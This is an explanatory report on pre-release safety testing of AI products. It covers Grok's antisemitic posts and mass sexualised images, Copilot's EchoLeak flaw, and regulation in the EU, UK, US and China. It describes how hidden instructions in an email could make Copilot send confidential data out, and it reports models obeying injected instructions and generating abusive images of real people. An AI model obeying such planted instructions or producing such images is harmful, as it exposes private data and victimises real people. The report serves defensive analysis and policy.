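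xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that these still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it had good evidence for them. They also told it to assume that the media and X users are biased. xAI had therefore kept much of its policy on controversial subjects.

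The company said the underlying model was not at fault. Musk seemed to disagree on 12 July, when he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions but there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Both explanations can be partly right. If xAI's experiments were sound, the old instructions set off the outburst. But an instruction to match the tone of a thread produces hate speech only in a model that will write it, and a model trained to refuse more firmly might have resisted the same instructions. xAI discloses little about its training data or how it controls the model, according to The Decoder, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much each cause contributed.

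A suitable test would have run real threads, including hostile ones, through the complete @grok system before the update went live. If the old instructions made Grok's reply extremist in one hostile thread in 100, a test on 300 hostile threads would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one extremist reply. Testing the model alone, or asking it single questions, could have missed the fault because it took both the instructions and other people's posts to trigger it.

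But xAI did not know that it was restoring the instructions, so its staff may have seen no reason to run such a test. A simpler check would still have found the extra lines before Grok wrote any replies. This check uses software to compare the full text that reaches the model with the approved version.

### Changing the instructions without a new release

Changing a model's instructions can alter its behaviour as much as retraining it. The change takes only minutes, whereas retraining takes long enough for a company to plan new tests.

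xAI relied heavily on instructions for safety. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains that the company put its refusal policy in the system prompt, and that its main safeguard against deception and political bias was to tell the model to avoid them. Grok 4 launched just after the July incident, so it was not the model that failed. But with this design, a mistake in the instructions can remove a safeguard while introducing a fault.

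Later models may be more sensitive to such mistakes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an automated audit that put the model in invented situations. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the newer model following system prompts more closely, which also makes good instructions more effective.

Publishing the instructions lets outsiders criticise them, but it shows only what the company meant to give the model. In July, old instructions reached the model through another part of the code. A company could avoid this by treating each change as a release, with a version number, a short set of tests and a way to undo it.

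Testing new instructions before release causes delay, which matters in an emergency. A company can reduce the delay by letting staff restore an earlier, tested version immediately and requiring tests only for new wording. It could also try new instructions on a small share of threads first. On X, however, everyone reading those threads would see any failures, so private testing beforehand matters more than it does for an ordinary chatbot.

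### The images of real people

By late 2025, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to alter the picture with a few words. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, users then began asking the bot to undress women and children in real photos. This surge of requests relied on the existing photo-editing feature.

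On 8 January 2026, X limited some of Grok's functions to paying subscribers. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said this changed nothing, because child abuse material is not a "premium privilege" (quoted in Greek in Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*). A week later, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026).

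Two organisations estimated how many images Grok had published:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of Grok's image posts | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The New York Times (2026) called its figure conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, used AI to help classify 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 of them were sexualised and applied that share to an estimated 4.6 million images on X.

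If the sample was random, chance would change the Center's total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" and the classifier's mistakes affect it much more. Neither total counts victims or crimes, since one person can appear in many images and some sexualised images are lawful.

The figure for children is less certain. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the Center's estimate as 23,000, which implies only about 100 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could widen it. If the Center had wrongly put one in 1,000 of the other images in this category, about 4,600 of the 23,000 would be mistakes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The Center's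 category was sexualised images of people who were likely to be children. Its estimate is neither a minimum nor a legal finding, though even 19,000 such images would be a very serious failure.

Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image could remain available at its own web address.

Red-teaming would have been enough to find this fault, without a statistical forecast. A tester with a photo of a consenting adult could have asked Grok to undress the person and seen within minutes whether it complied. If 65% of Grok's images were sexualised, a random sample of five would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one. Replaying old requests, as OpenAI does in deployment simulation, might have missed the scale of the problem, because users' requests changed so quickly after Musk's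 post.

It is unclear whether xAI ran such a test. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that the team in charge of preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. Other employees may also have worked on safety. An outside estimate put Grok's audience at 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. If the company knew what the feature could do and accepted it, more testing would not have helped, because the missing safeguard was a rule that would have stopped the launch.

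The main fault was in the product feature. Image-editing models do what users ask unless something prevents it, and X let users submit a stranger's photo and have the result posted publicly. Without changing the model, X could have let people edit only their own photos, or shown the result only to the person who asked. A private result could still be illegal or harmful, so the feature also needed filters on its output.

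The repair was incomplete. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people on request, even when the user said the person had not consented.

### What xAI tested and published

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote on 17 July that the company claimed to have tested the model internally. Its model card is dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. xAI's website page *Trust & Safety* now promises detailed cards for each of its frontier models.

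The Grok 4 card follows xAI's Risk Management Framework, which aims to prevent "severe, large-scale harms" from malicious use or from people losing control of AI. The company tested Grok 4 on biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion, deception, political bias and flattery. It also gave the model several thousand criminal or otherwise harmful requests in six languages. xAI tested the version for outside developers and, on some measures, the version on Grok's website.

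The Grok 4.20 card, dated 7 April 2026, covers similar ground under the renamed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The figures below are for the mode in which a single copy of Grok 4.20 does the work:

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful requests in chat | 0% | 0% |
| Agreed to harmful tasks using tools (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Obeyed hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |
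| Lied under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Gave substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs | 36% | 35% |

The zeros are rounded, so up to one harmful request in 200 could have succeeded. They also apply to single requests, whereas Grok went wrong in July while replying to threads. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published about six weeks before the surge in sexualised images, reports that Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the same set of requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it did not. The card also describes filters for child sexual abuse material, but these did not stop Grok from publishing sexualised images of children a few weeks later.

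The AgentDojo result is worrying for a bot that reads posts by strangers. Hidden instructions succeeded against Grok 4.20 almost three times as often as against the first Muse Spark. The rise from Grok 4's 2% may be partly due to a difference in the tests, because xAI tested Grok 4 with a warning about such attacks in its instructions and does not say whether Grok 4.20 had one.

Neither card contains a test of Grok's public replies on X. The closest tests measure political bias and agreement with users. xAI recognised in the Grok 4 card that bias in a model used on X could affect public debate. It measured bias by asking pairs of questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and having another model compare the tone of the answers. Grok 4 scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means significant bias. xAI asked each question outside a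 thread, so the test could not show whether Grok would join in when other people posted hate.

The two cards also report no tests of image editing. Grok 4.20 produces only text, and on X it calls a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make pictures. xAI mentions the tool in Grok 4.20's card but gives no test results for it, even though the card came out three months after the scandal. Because the image tool is separate, a text model can pass every test while the product publishes abusive images.

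The cards for newer models also state which version xAI tested and where people can use it. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company planned to add that model to X "at a later date" through a feature called Grok-in-X. The tests reported in the card could inform the decision to add the model to X, but the company could test the finished feature only later. SpaceXAI states that its results for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, describe the final released checkpoint unless otherwise noted.

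### The cases against X

European officials had asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts in September 2025, according to Sigmalive, but the images led to a formal case, which the European Commission announced on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, X must send the Commission a risk assessment before it deploys features with a critical impact on its risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, and whether it properly assessed and reduced the risks. The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's move to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

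Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and judged that it had the problem under control. Vergnolle analysed the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system that the reports should have covered, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Her findings don't settle whether X broke the law, because X may have sent the Commission a separate assessment of Grok. When X should have sent one is also debatable, since it added Grok's features over a long period.

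The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. The Commission can demand information, carry out inspections, order temporary measures, accept commitments from X or find that it broke the law (The Brussels Times, *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over separate issues, namely misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported in September that X was challenging the fine in court with the US government's support.

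Other governments acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Blocking the chatbot stops the harm immediately but also prevents all its harmless uses.

Musk responded to the British case by saying the UK wanted to suppress free speech, as PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* reports. This objection has some force against rules on offensive opinions like those in the July posts, many of which may have been lawful. It is much weaker against rules on sexual images of children or non-consenting adults.

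Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January under the UK's Online Safety Act. Among other things, it is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). In October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints about it. It stopped examining X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without reaching a finding, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports.

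Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with another update due before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds enough evidence, it will issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court could order internet providers to block the site.

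Ofcom can investigate X because users share content there, but gaps in the Act prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. Even so, Ofcom reports that, after discussions with the regulator, the company blocked the standalone service from generating images of real people in revealing clothes. The company later stopped people in the UK from using the service to make or view pornographic images.

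## Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product built on other companies' models

Musk's companies both trained Grok's models and ran the service where it went wrong, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot relies mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft sells Copilot as an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office software. Organisations use it on their own emails and files, so even a polite, accurate answer can do harm if the wrong person receives it.

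### One request, step by step

Suppose a sales manager opens Outlook and asks Copilot what a supplier has said about a late delivery. The model has never seen the firm's emails, so Copilot has to find the relevant ones and pass them on with the question. Microsoft explains the process in its application card for Copilot, a public description of how the product works and how the company tests it:

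1. The manager types the question in Outlook.
2. Copilot searches the firm's emails, files, chats and meetings through a service called Microsoft Graph. It uses only material that the manager already has permission to open. It can also search the web if the firm allows this.
3. Copilot adds the text it has found to the question and sends both to a model, along with Microsoft's own instructions.
4. When the answer comes back, Copilot runs it through content filters and checks for security, compliance and privacy. It may also look up more material.
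5. Copilot shows the answer in Outlook, where possible with links to the documents it used, and the manager decides whether to rely on it.

Microsoft calls this use of real documents grounding. It makes the model less likely to invent answers, because the relevant text is in the prompt. But it also puts the supplier's email, which an outsider wrote, into the same prompt as the firm's internal documents.

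The permission rule in step 2 protects a file only if the firm has restricted access to it. If someone has left a salary spreadsheet open to all staff, an employee who would never have found it can now get its contents by asking Copilot about pay.

### Why a model that passed its tests can leak

Many of a developer's safety tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests or produces offensive text. A typical leak involves neither a dangerous request nor offensive text. The manager asks a harmless question, and the model writes a good summary of a confidential contract. A filter for hate or violence isn't designed to block that summary, even if it is being sent to a competitor.

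An outsider can cause such a leak through indirect prompt injection. The model receives the manager's question, Microsoft's instructions and the supplier's email as one long text, and it has no fully reliable way of distinguishing the parts it should follow from the rest. The model's developer can test for this weakness in general but cannot test every product that will use the model. The damage depends on what the product lets the model read and where the product can send information.

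Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it a "lethal trifecta" when a system has access to private data, reads content an attacker can write, and can send data out. He had already seen attacks of this kind on about a dozen products.

Each of these features is fairly safe without the other two. An assistant that reads hostile web pages but has no private data has nothing to steal. If it reads only a firm's private files, an outsider has no way to instruct it. If it does both but cannot send anything out, a hidden instruction may spoil an answer, but the data stays with an employee who was allowed to see it. A product team can therefore create a serious risk by adding one useful feature to a product that passed its earlier tests. The team may not recognise the feature as a way to send data out, because any function that contacts an outside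 server could carry data.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found this combination in Copilot in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The team called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, the instructions could make it send confidential data to the attacker.

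Researchers call the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) repeats Aim's claim that it was the first known zero-click flaw in an AI product. Willison considered it an extended version of earlier attacks. Ravia (2025), in Aim Labs' account, warned that the same technique might work on other chatbots and agents that retrieve documents.

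The flaw could have exposed chat histories, documents and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot had defences against such attacks, but *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, reports that the attack got past several of them.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The security company Intruder lists a score of 7.5, or "high", in *CVE-2025-32711*. The lower score assumes that the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, which is hard to defend for an assistant whose purpose is to connect a firm's other systems.

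Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and customers did not have to do anything. Four months is a long time to leave open a flaw that an attacker could exploit just by sending an email. The public learned of it on 11 June.

According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. Customers would have had difficulty checking such a statement. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a separate problem in which attackers could have used Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft, which had more detailed records, searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the audit log.

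In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed another flaw that could let an outsider obtain information through Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) reports that it also scored 9.3 and was not known to have been exploited. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another in 2026. The public descriptions are too brief to show whether these flaws worked the same way as EchoLeak, but they show that the 2025 repair did not end this kind of risk.

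### The confidential emails

Copilot also mishandled private information without any attacker. Organisations can label an email as confidential and set data loss prevention policies to stop Copilot from processing labelled messages. In January 2026, a bug caused Copilot Chat to summarise such messages anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox.

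Microsoft told administrators that Copilot had "incorrectly processed" the labelled messages, according to the notice quoted in Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (2026). The company identified the problem on 21 January. It confirmed the bug publicly on 18 February and said it had deployed a fix worldwide, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026).

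Microsoft's defence was that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible because the messages were in the user's own folders. But a firm that labels an email and sets such a rule wants to keep the text away from the AI system, even if the user is allowed to read it. The bug also removed a layer of protection against attacks like EchoLeak, since attackers can use hidden instructions to steal only text that reaches the model.

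No test of the model would have found this bug, because the model did what it was asked with the text it received. A tester could have found it by putting one labelled email in each folder and asking Copilot to summarise them, but a test that used only the inbox would have passed.

### Who tests what

The February 2026 version of Copilot's application card lists models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft refers readers to the developers' own documents for details of the training data and for many of the models' known limitations. It tests Copilot itself for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, copying of protected material, insecure code and answers that its sources do not support. It also tests whether users or hidden instructions can get around the rules.

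Microsoft runs these tests with its safeguards switched on, so they cover what customers receive. But the card describes good and bad results only in words. A customer cannot learn from it how often hidden instructions succeed, or whether Copilot resists them better with one model than with another.

The choice of model could make a large difference, as Google found when it ran email attacks on two Gemini models. Copilot's models also change often. Berry (2026) reports in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* that GPT models remain the default, but Microsoft has also enabled Claude by default for commercial customers. If Copilot offered four models in ten applications, Microsoft would have 40 combinations to test and would have to repeat ten of those tests each time it replaced a model.

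For catastrophic dangers, Microsoft relies mainly on the companies that trained the models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five abilities: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, doing expert work without supervision, escaping human control and manipulating people on a large scale. Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough, Microsoft examines it more closely and rates each dangerous ability low, medium, high or critical. Senior executives can approve a release only if safeguards bring the risk down to low or medium. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for loss of control or manipulation.

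The framework applies to another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations. Customisation usually takes far less, so Microsoft can put a GPT or Claude model into Copilot without assessing it under the framework.

It is sensible for Microsoft to rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons assessments rather than duplicate them, because both companies have better access to their own models. But a mistake in those assessments could pass into Copilot unnoticed. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a closer arrangement, in which a joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, before release.

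Microsoft deals with the risk of leaking a firm's emails through its general rules for AI products, because it is not one of the framework's five dangers. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 AI products and features before release. It gave more than 450 cases a closer "Sensitive Uses" review, which covers uses that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Its specialist red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. Even if each operation covered a different product, that is only about one for every 25 products and features Microsoft reviews in a year. The company also hires outside testers and has agreements with government institutes.

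Copilot Cowork received the closer review. Microsoft announced it in March (Kahn, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*). The agent can send emails, schedule meetings and edit files, which gives the model more ways to do damage. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent's models. Testers tried to make the agent email the wrong people, act without approval or exceed the user's permissions.

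Microsoft says the results "showed a higher degree of resistance" to these and other risks, but it gives no success rate and no baseline for comparison. A small early-access programme began in late March, and Cowork became generally available in June. Microsoft says the early stage helped it find real problems and check its safeguards, but its account of the release does not describe the problems.

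The division of work looks roughly like this:

| Risk | Model developer | Microsoft | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Tests the model and trains it to refuse | Tests its own most advanced models and adds filters to Copilot | Reports misuse |
| Hidden instructions | Tests the model with simulated tools | Tests Copilot and Cowork with safeguards on | Decides which outside sources and tools to connect |
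| Exposure of private files | Has no access to the customer's files | Builds and tests the software that enforces permissions and labels | Sets the permissions and labels correctly |
| Wrong answers or actions | Measures general accuracy | Tests typical office tasks | Checks answers and approves actions |

Microsoft advises customers to start Cowork with a pilot group, control who can use it and review add-ons before installing them. Users can write up to 50 sets of instructions, called custom skills, which Microsoft does not validate. A large bank may have a security team that can test all of this, but a dentist's office probably does not and will depend on Microsoft's default settings.

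Customers also have to decide which companies may handle their data. Berry notes that text sent to Claude leaves Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, although Microsoft's data-protection terms still apply. According to a Microsoft notice about Claude in Word, Anthropic's models process document content when the option is on, and administrators can turn it off.

### Siri and Gemini

Apple has chosen a similar arrangement for Siri, its voice assistant. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini and would help power a more personal Siri. Apple planned to run these models on its devices and in its private cloud. The companies did not explain in the announcement how they would divide the safety testing.

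Apple can learn something about the original model from Google's published tests of Gemini, but not how Apple's version behaves when it reads someone's messages or acts in their apps. A personal Siri could easily combine private data, text from strangers and the ability to send messages, so Apple would need to test the finished assistant, as Microsoft does with Copilot.

### Limiting what the model can reach

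Models have become much better at resisting hidden instructions. In their tests, only 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon and 0.7% against Muse Spark 1.1, although Grok 4.20 did far worse. The rate could differ in a real product.

A rough calculation shows why a low rate may not be enough. The expected number of leaks is

N × r × q × e

where N is the number of hostile emails, r is the share that Copilot retrieves while answering questions, q is the chance that the model obeys the hidden instructions, and e is the chance that the data then has a way out. Suppose attackers send 100,000 emails, Copilot retrieves 10% of them, the model obeys 0.7% of those, and half of the resulting attempts find a way out. The result is 35 leaks. With a model ten times as resistant, there would still be three or four. If Microsoft closed every way out, there would be none, however often the model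 obeyed.

Restricting access also makes each leak less harmful. If an employee can open 100,000 files but needs only 1,000 for the job, removing the unnecessary permissions puts 99% of those files out of an attacker's reach. This protection works regardless of how the attacker words the instructions or which model Copilot uses.

Microsoft uses both approaches. To help the model resist attacks, it uses filters that detect them and a technique called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted instructions. It also limits access to reduce the damage from attacks that succeed, which is reasonable because some will. Cowork, for example, cannot read encrypted files or delete files in the company's shared storage.

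Cowork's main protection is to ask the user before it sends an email, posts a message or changes a file. But users can choose "Don't ask again" for the rest of a conversation, and according to the transparency report, Cowork does not ask if the user gave permission in the original request. People who see many approval requests may also stop reading them, as Meta's executives acknowledged about their own agent. Nor does approval protect against actions that don't trigger a request. EchoLeak, for example, could send data out without the user doing anything.

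A stricter design would cut off some of the model's access whenever it reads text from outside the firm. While summarising a supplier's email, for instance, Copilot could lose access to other files or the ability to contact outside servers. But firms would then lose much of what they pay for, because many useful tasks require outside text, internal files and outside communication together. To answer a customer's question about prices, an assistant has to read the customer's email, look up an internal price list and send a reply.

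Firms could apply the stricter design to tasks that don't need all three, and use human approval and resistant models for the rest. No fixed set of tests can cover every hidden instruction an attacker might write. Access rules can fail too, as the bug with confidential emails showed, but Microsoft can check most of them with a fixed set of tests, such as placing one labelled email in every folder, and repeat the tests after each update.

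## What governments can ask for before release

A firm that buys Copilot has to take much of Microsoft's testing on trust. A government can ask for more, either by law or by agreement with the developer. The main regimes differ in what triggers a duty, what the company must assess, who sees the results before release and whether officials can stop it:

| Regime | What triggers it | What the tests or assessments cover | Who sees the results before release | Can officials stop a release? |
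|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Computing power used in training, or a decision based on abilities and reach | Large-scale risks from the model | The European Commission, by the release date | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU, plus a feature with a critical impact | Risks from the whole service | The company and, in the Commission's view, the Commission | No approval needed, but the Commission can order urgent measures |
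| US voluntary process | A classified level of hacking ability | Hacking ability | Federal agencies | Not under the process, but the government has used export controls |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power, with extra duties for large companies | Catastrophic risks | Nobody outside the company | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | A public service that could influence opinion | Training data and answers | The internet regulator | Yes |

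Only the Digital Services Act bases its requirements on the size of the audience. The other regimes may require the same checks for a release to a billion people as for one to a thousand.

### The EU's rules for models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the kind of large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers can estimate the number of calculations before training begins, so the Commission can learn about a model before there is anything to test.

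Computing power is a poor guide to how many people a model will affect. The small model that most people get in a search engine may have taken far less computing power to train than the flagship. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable. The Act's criteria for this decision include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular office assistant could easily pass that mark, but people who read an AI overview without signing in may not count as registered users.

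Developers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Google's own framework covers similar dangers.

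The Code also requires a model report, which sets out the test results, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release the model. They can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that they are acting in good faith and they supply an interim version at once. The AI Office may therefore get the evidence only on the day of release, which leaves no time to repeat a test or question a conclusion beforehand.

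The AI Office sees more than the public, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. For example, Commission officials can ask Google for the launch thresholds that its published report on Argon leaves out.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

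A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually doesn't have these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat the company as the developer of a new model only if it retrains the model using more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its own framework.

### The EU's rules for platforms

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers services, not models. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess the risks of their services every year and before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public health, the protection of children, and people's physical and mental well-being. These include many everyday harms that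 developers' frameworks for catastrophic risk leave out.

The company first decides whether a feature's impact is critical. If it decides that a new chatbot is a minor addition, it may skip the risk assessment, and the regulator may find out only when something goes wrong. The Commission's case against X over Grok is partly about whether X made such an assessment and sent it to the Commission. Platforms publish their risk reports only after an independent audit, so the public sees them later than the regulator does.

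One release can fall under both laws. Suppose that a social network with 100 million monthly users in the EU adds a chatbot that replies under people's posts, and that its owner trained the model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The owner would have to take these steps:

1. Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ calculations.
2. Test the model for systemic risks and, if it has signed the Code, give the AI Office a model report by the release date.
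3. Assess the chatbot as part of the network before switching it on. This means asking, for example, whether users could get it to alter photos of strangers, how it answers teenagers, and whether the recommendation system would spread its worst replies.
4. Report serious incidents with the model after launch, keep reducing the network's risks and submit to a yearly audit.

A test of whether the model helps with biological weapons belongs in step 2, and a test of whether it joins in with hate speech in a thread belongs in step 3. To prevent duplication, under the preamble to the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in that act if the platform has followed the Digital Services Act. The presumption does not hold if there are significant risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Help with weapons is probably such a risk, so the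 owner would still need the model tests.

If the network had licensed the model from an outside developer, the developer would be responsible for steps 1 and 2 and the network for step 3. The developer might never see a hostile thread, and the network might know little about the model's training. But the network could not use the developer's tests as an excuse, because Article 34 covers the whole feature, no matter who made the model.

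### China's fixed pass marks

China sets numerical standards for ordinary answers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not tools that a firm uses only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. In practice, it needs the regulator's acceptance before launch.

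The national cybersecurity standards committee published the pass marks in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which later became the basis of a national standard. They include:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
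| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

In China, the provider draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which must cover 31 kinds of risk. Western developers would also test for some of these risks, such as discrimination and privacy violations. Others concern the state's political values, so a model can fail for giving a true answer that the government dislikes. The pass rates measure compliance with censorship as well as safety.

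Publishing the pass marks lets a small company know what it has to achieve, and the limit on needless refusals stops a provider from passing by refusing everything. But samples of this size cannot rule out rare failures. Even if a service refused all 300 dangerous questions, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as 1%. A pass mark of 90% also allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, although the rate in ordinary use may be much lower because the test questions focus on risky subjects.

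### American tests by agreement

No US federal law requires a company to show the government a model before release. Instead, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached theirs on 5 May 2026.

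According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. These are the right versions for finding out what a model could do for a determined attacker, but they are less useful for predicting how Gemini will behave in a search engine or Grok in a social media thread.

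The announcement includes no minimum testing period and no commitment to publish reports. But in late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1.

According to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar agreement with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and research into how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. This research relates more closely to the problems people have had with ChatGPT and Meta AI than tests of hacking ability do.

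### The 30-day window

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit flaws in software. This alarmed officials in Washington. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for testing the most powerful models. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that he had put off signing an earlier version over concerns that it would hold back American companies.

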